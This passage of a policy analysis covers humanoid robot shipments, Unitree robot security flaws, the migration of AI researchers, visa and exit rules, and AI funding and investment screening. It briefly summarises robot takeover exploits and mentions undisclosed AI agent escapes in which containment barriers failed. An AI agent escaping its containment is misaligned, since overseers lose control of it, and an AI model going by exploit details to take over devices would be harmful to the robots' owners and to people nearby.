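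Shipments suggest that 100,000 is too high. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of just over 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. Reaching 100,000 would take another 62,000 in the last quarter, nearly four times as many as in the third. Morgan Stanley has repeatedly been too cautious, raising its forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000 and then 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Even so, shipments for the year are more likely to total 50,000 to 60,000. The ministry could still announce 100,000 if it counts unsold robots or uses a broader definition of a humanoid.

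### What the robots can do

According to MERICS's spring 2026 report, most of these robots worked in small trials, moving boxes or sorting parts, and they struggled with fiddly jobs such as assembling cables. The founder of UBTech said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. The robots in videos of dancing and kickboxing were mostly following a script or a human operator.

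Low efficiency makes humanoid robots harder to justify financially. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid should cost no more than 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages at 80,000 yuan a year. Industrial models cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. By that standard, a robot that did half as much as a person in the same hours should cost no more than 80,000 yuan, though it could make up some of the difference by working nights.

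Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports MERICS. ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) reports that most humanoids still have only a few pre-programmed skills or need an operator, and that companies have tested them mainly in controlled settings. The article cites MERICS, so it is only partly independent. It also describes a Japan Airlines trial at Tokyo's Haneda airport, in which a humanoid helps lift heavy containers. In footage the article describes, a robot from the Chinese arms company Norinco drops a mock explosive charge, but the footage did not show whether the robot was acting on its own.

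Robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. In April, robots from the Chinese company Honor took the first six places in a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing and beat the human world record, according to state media. Tang and colleagues report that one Chinese company's robot hand lasts for 500,000 grasps without a load. At one grasp every ten seconds, it would wear out after about 174 eight-hour shifts, and probably sooner if it were gripping objects.

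Sales have nevertheless grown more than fivefold in a year, according to IDC. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. A robot can greet visitors without being as productive as a factory worker, so poor skills have not held back these sales. This matters for safety because many of the new robots will be near children and untrained passers-by rather than behind a factory fence.

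### The maker's risks and the user's

A robot's maker and its user can prevent different accidents. The maker writes the software, sends out updates and decides who can connect to the robot remotely. The user decides where it works, who stands near it and which network it joins.

| What could go wrong | What the maker can do | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes the robot move dangerously | Test the update and withdraw it if it fails | Try it on one robot first |
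| A stranger takes control | Secure the setup process and online accounts | Limit who can get near the robot or its network |
| The robot records private rooms | Limit what data it sends out | Keep it out of those rooms |
| The robot hits someone | Limit its speed and force | Keep people at a distance and train operators |

Security researchers have studied Unitree more than most other robot makers. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported on a hidden means of access in an older Unitree robot. Unitree replied that its newer models, including the humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected.

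Five months later, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw that did affect the newer models. The flaw gave an attacker within wireless range complete control of two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. A hijacked robot could then take over others nearby. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots share basic software, a setup process and online services, so a flaw in one model can appear in others.

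Counting only humanoids therefore understates how many robots one mistake could affect. Unitree made about a third of the humanoids shipped in 2025 and also sells four-legged robots, a market in which Chinese makers have nearly 70 per cent of world sales, according to Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026). A flaw in a shared component such as Nvidia's Jetson software could spread further, perhaps affecting robots from five or more Chinese makers at once.

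Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that every G1 they examined used the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them against the others. The robot also sent the status of its battery, joints and running programs to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Mayoral-Vilches's longer account, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers in China and reports that a single program on the robot handled both updates and incoming commands. Whoever controlled that channel might be able to change how the robot behaves.

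Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1 a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which goes further than their evidence. The robot could stream from its cameras and microphones, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent sound or video to the servers. Their company also develops security software for robots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Yet they considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other makers may be doing worse.

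In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two further flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the robot for developers. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that either could give an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. One attack relied on a Unitree online service that did not check whether a customer owned the robot. Laflamme used only two robots in one room to test whether the attack could spread, so how far it would spread in practice is unknown.

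Unitree fixed the online service in July, which protected every robot without owners having to do anything. The remaining fixes had to reach each robot individually. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

Users can reduce some of these dangers themselves. A robotics expert at ZHAW, a Swiss university that owns a humanoid, argued that its robot was still secure after the 2025 disclosure, noting that an attacker would have to be in the same room. A locked laboratory offers good protection against such an attacker, but a shop or theme park does not.

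Robot makers are also slow to repair known flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database in which only half of the 255 entries for robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of the entries for AI software. If a Chinese maker does not fix a flaw, a foreign government may be unable to force it to, and would then have to deal with the robots' owners.

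## Tracking where AI researchers train and work

Analysts can use customs records to track where chips and robots go. For researchers, they can use published papers and online career histories to learn which countries train the people who develop frontier AI and which countries employ them.

### How to follow researchers

Analysts usually start with a leading AI conference, because its reviewers have already picked out strong researchers. They take a random sample of accepted papers and look up where each author earned a first degree, did graduate study and works now. The country of the first degree serves as a proxy for country of origin, since few researchers' birthplaces are listed online. Analysts can sample a later conference to see where newer researchers train and work, or look up the original authors again to see whether they have moved.

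MacroPolo (2020), a Chicago think tank run by the Paulson Institute, randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and traced where their 675 authors had trained and worked. Many people in the industry considered NeurIPS the top AI research conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for 2022, and The Economist repeated it in 2026 with about 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025.

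The Economist's results in the table come from City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, and the size of the 2025 conference comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The figures for where authors worked in 2019 and 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
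|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | No figure |
| Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 37% | No figure | nearly 70% |

China's rise began before the table's first year. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported in 2019 that the number of NeurIPS authors with undergraduate degrees from China had grown nearly tenfold in a decade.

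Up to 2022, the United States did not lose the Chinese researchers it used to attract, although the table could suggest that it did. In 2019, 27 per cent of the authors at American institutions had first degrees from China, which made them 16 per cent of all authors (0.59 × 0.27). By 2022 their share of the authors at American institutions had risen to 38 per cent, according to a Paulson Institute figure quoted by KrASIA, and they were still 16 per cent of all authors (0.42 × 0.38). But China was by then educating so many more of the authors that the proportion of its graduates working at American institutions had fallen from 56 per cent in 2019 to about a third.

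NeurIPS also accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of Chinese-educated authors working outside China roughly tripled, while the number working in China rose about twelvefold. Publishing at NeurIPS is probably less exclusive than it was, so not all of the 2025 authors are equivalent to those from 2019.

More researchers are staying at home in India too, so tension between the United States and China can't be the whole reason. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian researchers in its 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. Across all countries, the share of researchers working outside their home country fell from 55 to 42 per cent. The United States was still by far the most common workplace for roughly the top 2 per cent of researchers.

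### Why one generation stayed and the next did not come

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked up some of the 2019 authors again. In 2019, 100 of the 675 had first degrees from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

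The sample of 100 is small, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also counted an institution as American if its headquarters were in the United States, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed, even though China is the host jurisdiction. Even so, the result fits older evidence. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 87 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at American institutions in September 2022.

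These researchers stayed despite several reasons to leave. From 2018 they faced visa delays and talk of a complete ban on Chinese students. Prosecutors accused some Chinese researchers of spying, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Chinese companies had also begun to offer work at the forefront of AI, which had been hard to find in China a few years earlier.

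A country can keep most of its foreign researchers even as fewer new ones arrive, because people who already have a job, a home and perhaps children at school are less likely to move than a 22-year-old choosing a graduate programme. Losing 13 researchers in 100 over six years works out at about 2.3 per cent a year. If the United States had 1,000 top researchers from China and lost 23 of them each year, while China produced 100 new ones, 23 of those 100 would have to move to the United States each year to keep the total at 1,000.

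| New researchers who come to the United States | Yearly departures | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 23 | +33 |
| 34 | 23 | +11 |
| 20 | 23 | −3 |

The United States keeps the same share of its existing researchers in every row, so measuring retention alone would not reveal the difference between rows. The total would also take years to fall noticeably. City AM reports that about three-fifths of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees also did their graduate study in China, so American universities never had the chance to keep them.

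### What DeepSeek's authors can tell us

Another way to sample researchers is to start with a company. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the researchers behind five papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose career histories they found, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on the careers of the other 85.

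Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". Eighty of the authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and they had more citations on average than the rest. Only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers had never left China. Foreign experience therefore seems to be more common among the team's core members than among the others. But 63 per cent of those with American ties in the 2025 study had spent just one year in the United States.

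The update also reports that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This isn't a rate of return and doesn't contradict Carnegie's result, because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, many of whom would naturally live in China. Carnegie's figure is the better estimate of how many leave the United States because Carnegie started with people who were there and followed them forward. The update also found that the length of a stay in America did not predict who returned, but only 13 authors had spent five years or more there.

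### Who is missing from the samples

A conference sample covers only people who publish. Frontier laboratories keep much of their work secret, so an engineer who joined OpenAI straight from university and repairs failed training runs may never appear at NeurIPS. If some companies publish more than others, the sample misses more people in some countries than in others. DeepSeek's papers name hundreds of people, so its staff are far easier to trace than those of a laboratory that publishes little.

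Robotics engineers are even harder to track. Some publish at robotics conferences, but people who know how to grind a roller screw or keep an actuator factory running have little reason to write papers. An analyst could look at patents, as Moretti did for inventors, or at online job histories. Both sources have gaps, because companies keep some techniques secret and many Chinese engineers do not post their careers on LinkedIn.

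Safety specialists publish, but a general sample of researchers contains too few of them to compare countries. If 2 per cent of authors worked on safety, a sample of 675 would include about 14. Tracking where safety researchers work requires a separate sample, drawn from safety papers and from the evaluation teams at laboratories and government institutes.

A first degree is also an imperfect guide to origin, since someone who grew up in Chengdu and took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American. The samples also weight everyone equally, so they don't show how much a single person can matter. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at top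 universities.

### What a researcher takes along

Unwritten know-how spreads between neighbouring laboratories, and it also crosses borders when researchers move. A researcher who has seen twenty approaches to training a model fail can save a new employer months of work and a lot of compute.

Researchers also bring contacts. CSET found that half of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad collaborated internationally, often with colleagues in the country they probably came from. Among the other leading researchers, 38 per cent did so. A visa refusal can therefore prevent a researcher's future collaborations as well as the move.

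Engineers also take safety practices with them when they change employers. An engineer who worked on the agent escapes that OpenAI did not disclose publicly would know which barriers failed and how long it took anyone to notice. Confidentiality agreements would limit what that engineer could tell a new employer, but the engineer would still be in the habit of checking the right things. None of the talent trackers measures how often safety practices spread this way.

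ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singaporean analyst surnamed Li, who expects this "tacit layer" to stop moving as borders tighten. Li thinks famous researchers and founders will still find ways to cross, but students and mid-career engineers will have a harder time. The rules the United States and China introduced in 2026 seem likely to have that effect.

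### Visas and exit permits

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for several years, normally for $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. A presidential proclamation in September 2025 added a $100,000 payment for many new workers. The payment generally does not apply to foreign students already in the country, which matters to AI laboratories that recruit from American universities.

In June 2026, a Massachusetts judge struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the government's appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Donald Trump still extended the order for a year, and around the start of October a California judge also ruled against it, this time because agencies had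 skipped the required rulemaking steps.

The government has also proposed permanent fees through ordinary rulemaking, which might resolve the California judge's objection. The Massachusetts judge's objection, that the payment was an unlawful tax, could be harder to overcome.

| Country | Rule | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $100,000 payment for many new H-1B workers | Extended in September, but two judges have ruled against it |
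| United States | $103,265 fee for H-1B petitions under the annual cap | Proposed in August |
| United States | $70,000 fee for a graduate's first period of work after a degree, $30,000 for any later one | Proposed in October |
| United States | Foreign students need approval to stay beyond four years | Final rule issued in July |
| China | Exit bans for endangering "industrial or technological security" | In force since 15 September |
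| China | Leading AI staff, and some of their relatives, need permission to travel | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has proposed a permanent H-1B fee that would apply more broadly than the 2025 order. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would cover every petition under the annual cap, including those for holders of advanced American degrees. Universities are exempt from the cap, so the fee would apply to a company's new engineer but not to a professor. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge for the work permission that many foreign graduates use before they get an H-1B. If both proposals became final, the new fees for a graduate who used two periods of post-study work and then got an H-1B would total $203,265.

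That is a small sum to the largest companies. An opinion column on Magzter cites reports that Meta offered senior AI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and notes that eight of the 12 recruits to its superintelligence laboratory had graduated from universities in mainland China. A start-up would have much more trouble paying $203,265 for someone who has just finished a doctorate. The fees would therefore tend to push junior researchers towards rich companies or out of the country. Some companies would rather move the work abroad. Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that Google's parent, Alphabet, and other large users of the visa have moved to expand in India.

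The limit on student stays also matters for AI because US doctorates commonly take five or six years, and many students will now need government approval partway through. Alonso (2026), in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, reported warnings that the post-study fee would deter people from coming to study. The department argued that reducing fraud outweighs any harm to employers and universities.

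China mostly tries to stop researchers from leaving. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that China may now stop citizens who break technology import or export rules from leaving the country. Those who commit offences abroad can face a ban of six months to three years once they return. Analysts told AFP that the wording is vague enough to cover many people, and that how officials use it will become clear only through cases.

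The less formal restrictions are more clearly about AI. According to InternetUA's summary of a September Bloomberg report, China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the beginning of 2026. Officials have since told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also need permission, even for short trips.

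### Job contracts and company purchases

Employment law affects how easily know-how spreads within a cluster. California has long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 it has also voided those signed elsewhere. Trade-secret law still forbids departing researchers from taking files. Massachusetts, home of Boston Dynamics, has limited most non-competes to one year since 2018. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the ban and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

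Chinese law lets employers impose non-competes of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know company secrets, provided the employer pays compensation. Two years is a long time in AI, where open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on general tests. An engineer who waits that long may know little that competitors have not already worked out. The same delay matters less to an employer hiring a specialist in gears or motors, whose knowledge goes out of date more slowly.

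A company that wants a whole team can buy the employer or hire most of its staff at once. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger, though it allowed the deal. Governments can thus review this kind of hiring even when no company is sold.

China has gone further, forcing Meta to undo its purchase of the AI agent company Manus for about $2 billion, even though Manus's Chinese founders had already moved the company's legal seat to Singapore. Bloomberg suggests that such measures may push ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave, because leaving becomes harder once their work matters to the state.

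### Would keeping researchers out weaken a rival?

Supporters of restrictions can point to Yang and to the authors of DeepSeek's papers who had trained in America. Every returnee may bring home methods that took an American laboratory years to learn, and export controls on chips do nothing to stop that. A researcher with relatives in China may also be vulnerable to pressure from a government that decides when those relatives can travel. (The Trump administration's own case for the visa fees is mostly about fraud and American workers, so it does not depend on this argument.)

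The trouble is that a researcher whom the United States turns away does not stop doing research. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers want to come. If they behave like the 2019 group, admitting them means that 87 will still be at American institutions six years later and ten will be at Chinese ones. If the United States refuses them all, perhaps 70 will stay in China and 30 will go to other countries. Refusal then weakens China's cluster only if one returnee is worth more to it than seven researchers who never left:

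10 × value of a returnee > 70 × value of someone who stayed in China

The figure of 70 is a guess, and a few returnees probably are worth that much. But Yang had just finished his first degree when he left for Carnegie Mellon, and no visa officer could have known that he would found Moonshot. A rule broad enough to keep him out would also have kept out most of the 87 who stayed. The inequality does not include what the United States would lose by excluding them.

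In a policy brief on the DeepSeek study, Stanford HAI likewise urges the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science education at home. That is the better case on present evidence, but the 2019 group formed its plans under older rules, and a group that arrives in 2027 might not stay at the same rate. Scrapping the fees would not bring back the earlier pattern either, because nearly 70 per cent of NeurIPS 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees were already working in China when they submitted their papers in May 2025, four months before the first $100,000 fee.

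A laboratory can guard against the theft of model weights by limiting which employees can copy them, regardless of nationality. But employees also have unwritten know-how, and no visa rule can separate it from their knowledge of safety practices. A Chinese laboratory that hires someone with experience of containing dangerous models may become both more capable and less likely to lose control of a model.

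China's exit rules may keep today's engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing, but a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether the government would let them leave again.

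## Following the money: venture capital, state funds and sovereign wealth

The people who fund a laboratory's researchers and chips often get a say in what it does. An analyst can trace their influence by looking up a company's investors and the backers behind each one, then finding out who chooses the investments, what they expect in return and how long they will wait. The contracts matter as much as the size of a stake, because an investor with 5 per cent of the shares may have a board seat or the right to block a sale.

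| Source of money | Who decides | What they expect | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US venture capital | Partners in private investment firms | A large profit when the company lists or someone buys it | About ten years, the usual life of a fund |
| Large US technology companies | Their executives | Cloud customers, access to models and a share of profits | As long as their own shareholders allow |
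| Chinese guidance funds and subsidies | Officials set priorities, and hired managers pick firms | Home-grown technology and local industry, as well as profit | Up to 20 years |
| Gulf sovereign funds | Boards close to the ruling families | Profit, and an AI industry at home to reduce reliance on oil | Decades, if oil income holds up |
| European public programmes | Officials and expert panels | Research, public services and local companies | The length of a grant or contract |

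### Why American investment looks 23 times as large as China's

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, $20.9 billion into those in Europe and $12.4 billion into those in China. The figures come from Quid, a database of venture capital and similar deals, and leave out most Chinese state funding.

Much of that money passes through government guidance funds, which officials set up to attract other investors to industries they want to promote. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is about $7.7 billion a year. Adding this to China's private investment in 2025 would reduce the American lead from 23:1 to about 14:1. If the funds invested it all in the last ten of those years, the lead would be about 9:1.

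State money matters more over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, private investment came to $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Including China's guidance funds cuts this to 2.4 to 1, though the periods don't quite match. Adding American public money makes little difference, since Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI at only $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. The 23-to-1 ratio therefore fairly describes private investment in one extraordinary year, but it greatly exaggerates the gap in what the two countries have spent on AI.

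Quid's private investment figure also leaves out what large companies spend on their own data centres. Five of the largest American buyers planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than twice the country's private AI investment in 2025.

The totals assign investment to the country where the company is based, but much of the money comes from elsewhere. The Japanese company SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, which was equal to 14 per cent of the American total. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres. Yet the United Arab Emirates is not among the 15 countries with the most private AI investment in 2025, because any money MGX puts into an American company counts towards the American total.

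Gulf governments also want data centres at home. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced a $5 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business in May 2025. Gulf state investors can wait longer for returns than venture funds can, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Europe's public programmes are much smaller. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, of which the United Kingdom awarded $1.6 billion. The total is less than a fifth of what private investors put into European AI companies in 2025 alone. The count excludes grants, so it understates public support.

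### China's trillion-yuan fund

In December 2025 China launched a national venture capital fund to support young technology firms. MERICS describes it and its regional funds as having allocated 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to robotics and other new technologies. But Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, explains that the central government has provided only 100 billion yuan and hopes to attract the other 900 billion. Earlier guidance funds had a combined target of about $1.5 trillion by the end of 2021, but had invested only $912 billion by 2023.

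The national fund invests through three regional funds, which back smaller sub-funds. Two of the regions, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area, contain the Shanghai and Shenzhen robot clusters. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each regional fund at more than 50 billion yuan. The national fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes, and Zhu reports that the finance ministry will judge it on policy results rather than short-term profits.

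China's national venture capital guidance fund must put at least 70 per cent of its money into very young companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) reports in an AI-written summary that the fund favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan in each. Unitree and Moonshot are far too valuable to qualify, so the fund is more likely to create competitors for them than to invest in them.

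Tracing ownership alone would understate the government's influence. Suppose a sub-fund buys 10 per cent of a robot maker, and a tenth of the sub-fund's money came from the central government. The government indirectly owns just 1 per cent of the robot maker, but its priorities influenced which companies the sub-fund considered.

It is unclear how much of the fund will go to robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) called robotics a focus nine months before the launch. Xinhua's list of industries at the launch included AI, chips and aerospace but did not name robotics. Even if the fund reaches its target, it will have about $14 billion a year to invest across all of these industries.

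Cities and provinces offer more direct help. *Financing, Subsidies Quietly Fuel Yangtze River Delta’s Robotics Boom* (Chen, 2025) reports that Shanghai gives up to 50 million yuan to a single project. MERICS reports that some local governments pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of automation projects or subsidise humanoid buyers. Purchase subsidies can raise sales, so higher sales do not necessarily show that the robots are useful.

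### Does venture capital create AI firms?

Rishabh and Shreeti tested which features of an economy are associated with having AI firms. They scored venture capital from 0 to 100, based on the number of deals relative to economic output. Economies with higher scores were more likely to have at least one AI firm worth over $500 million, and tended to have more of these firms. After controlling for the size of the economy, bank credit and the stock market, a score ten points higher was associated with about 39 per cent more AI firms. In a separate test that controlled for research spending, the figure was about 20 per cent.

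Bank credit was less strongly associated with AI firms than venture capital was. Once the model included venture capital, bank credit did not help predict whether an economy had any AI firms, and its link with their number was only marginally significant. Rishabh and Shreeti suggest that young AI firms lack the collateral and steady income that banks want. Established robot makers find it easier to borrow. For example, according to Chen, Estun Automation, which makes industrial robots in Nanjing, used a seven-year bank loan to help buy the German company CLOOS.

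The main tests compared 68 to 74 economies, each measured only once, so they cannot show that venture capital causes AI firms to form. Investors may go where promising firms already exist, or good universities may attract both. Some of the association may come from the study's minimum valuation, since a private company usually gets a valuation by selling shares to investors. A country whose banks or wealthy families funded equally good firms might appear to have fewer of them.

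Better evidence would come from tracking the same economies for many years, ideally through a change in venture capital unrelated to AI. In 1979, for example, the United States made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital.

Rishabh and Shreeti also studied where AI firms invest their own money. Between 2010 and 2025, American AI firms made 64 per cent of their deals at home, and Chinese firms made 74 per cent. The percentages are based on the number of deals, so a $1 million investment counts as much as a $1 billion one.

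The Chinese figure is more surprising because China has only 20 per cent of the AI firms in the study, compared with 56 per cent in the United States. Chinese firms invest at home 3.7 times as often as they would if they chose among all the firms at random, and American firms 1.1 times as often. AI firms in every other economy also invest heavily in the United States, but Chinese firms do not.

### How funding can change the risk

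Investors' power over AI companies is easier to document than its effect on safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its biggest investor, Microsoft, had no board seat. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Most of the staff had also threatened to leave, so Microsoft's offer may not have been decisive. Investors put more explicit pressure on OpenAI in its 2025 funding round, which could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

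A state can gain influence with much less money. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

None of this proves that investors made an AI system more dangerous. A venture fund with ten years to make a profit probably wants products on sale quickly, which could shorten testing. But investors can also lose money if a product harms people and leads to lawsuits. Even an official who can wait 20 years for a profit may want a factory to open before being considered for promotion.

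Safety work may lose out when a company needs its chips for products. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. There is no record of whether investors had anything to do with the shortage. In robotics, MERICS finds that capabilities are advancing much faster than safety research, although Chinese researchers published a plan for safer embodied AI in September 2025.

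### Are there too many humanoid makers?

Cheap money can also fund many companies doing the same work. China has about 150 humanoid makers, according to a figure that MERICS cites from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency. If Unitree made about a third of the world's humanoids in 2025, the other Chinese makers averaged only about 55 robots each.

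Safety costs more per robot when a company makes few robots. If a thorough security check costs 2 million yuan a year (a hypothetical figure), it adds about 36,000 yuan to the cost of each robot for a company that makes 55, but less than 450 yuan for one that makes 4,500. MERICS says the industry is in a price war, which gives small makers a strong reason to skip the check.

An NDRC official has said that overcrowding could lead to excess capacity and less money for research. Yicai's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) reported that the agency again urged robot makers to avoid blind expansion in August 2026. Li's *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (2026) also found that mass production was running ahead of proven demand. BFM.ru's *Пекин замедляет IPO компаний, которые развивают роботов-гуманоидов?* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities doubt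 the industry will be profitable, despite investors' enthusiasm for its shares, and asks whether Beijing is slowing the companies' stock market listings.

These warnings do not measure how much capacity is wasted, and some duplication is useful because 150 companies can try more designs than five. The government could also reduce the waste without closing companies. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports that the NDRC plans to build a system for collecting training data from real robots and to expand a library of training scenarios.

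If the warnings are right, though, many of these companies will fail, and their robots could stay in shops and warehouses with nobody left to fix security flaws. The security risk is an inference from how robots receive updates, but a buyer could reasonably ask who would maintain the software if the maker closed.

### Screening investment across borders

Governments can restrict who funds these companies by screening foreign investment in domestic companies (inbound screening) and investment abroad by their own investors (outbound screening). The United States and China now do both.

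| Country | Inbound screening | Outbound screening |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes | A Treasury programme has applied since January 2025, and the department proposed a much broader rule in October 2026 |
| China | An office under the NDRC reviews foreign investments for security risks, under rules from 2021 | Order No. 837 has applied since July 2026 |

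The law firm Troutman notes that CFIUS treats even a company incorporated in the United States as foreign if foreign nationals control it. The Treasury is considering faster reviews for investors it already knows, according to PolicyRisk's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). That could help Gulf funds, which repeatedly invest in American companies.

The current US outbound investment rule bans investment in some Chinese AI developers, depending on what their systems are for or how much computing went into training them. For others, investors only have to notify the Treasury. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that a new Treasury proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The proposal's definition of AI includes humanoids, industrial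 robots and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The ban on US investment would therefore cover a small Chinese company that writes warehouse robot software as well as a frontier laboratory.

A broad ban is easier to apply than a computing threshold, which goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. But a ban does little to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

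Meta's purchase of Manus is the best recent example of a blocked deal. In 2025 the US Treasury examined an earlier investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark, but Rhodium Group reports that the company's move from China to Singapore made the review hard to justify. Despite the move, China's NDRC banned the foreign takeover in a one-line statement on 27 April 2026, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported.

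The law firm O'Melveny says this was the first time China had used its inbound review rules to undo a completed deal. By then, Meta had paid and Manus's employees had joined the company, according to Quartz (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The order could return Manus to its former owners, but Meta's engineers would keep anything they had learned from Manus's employees.

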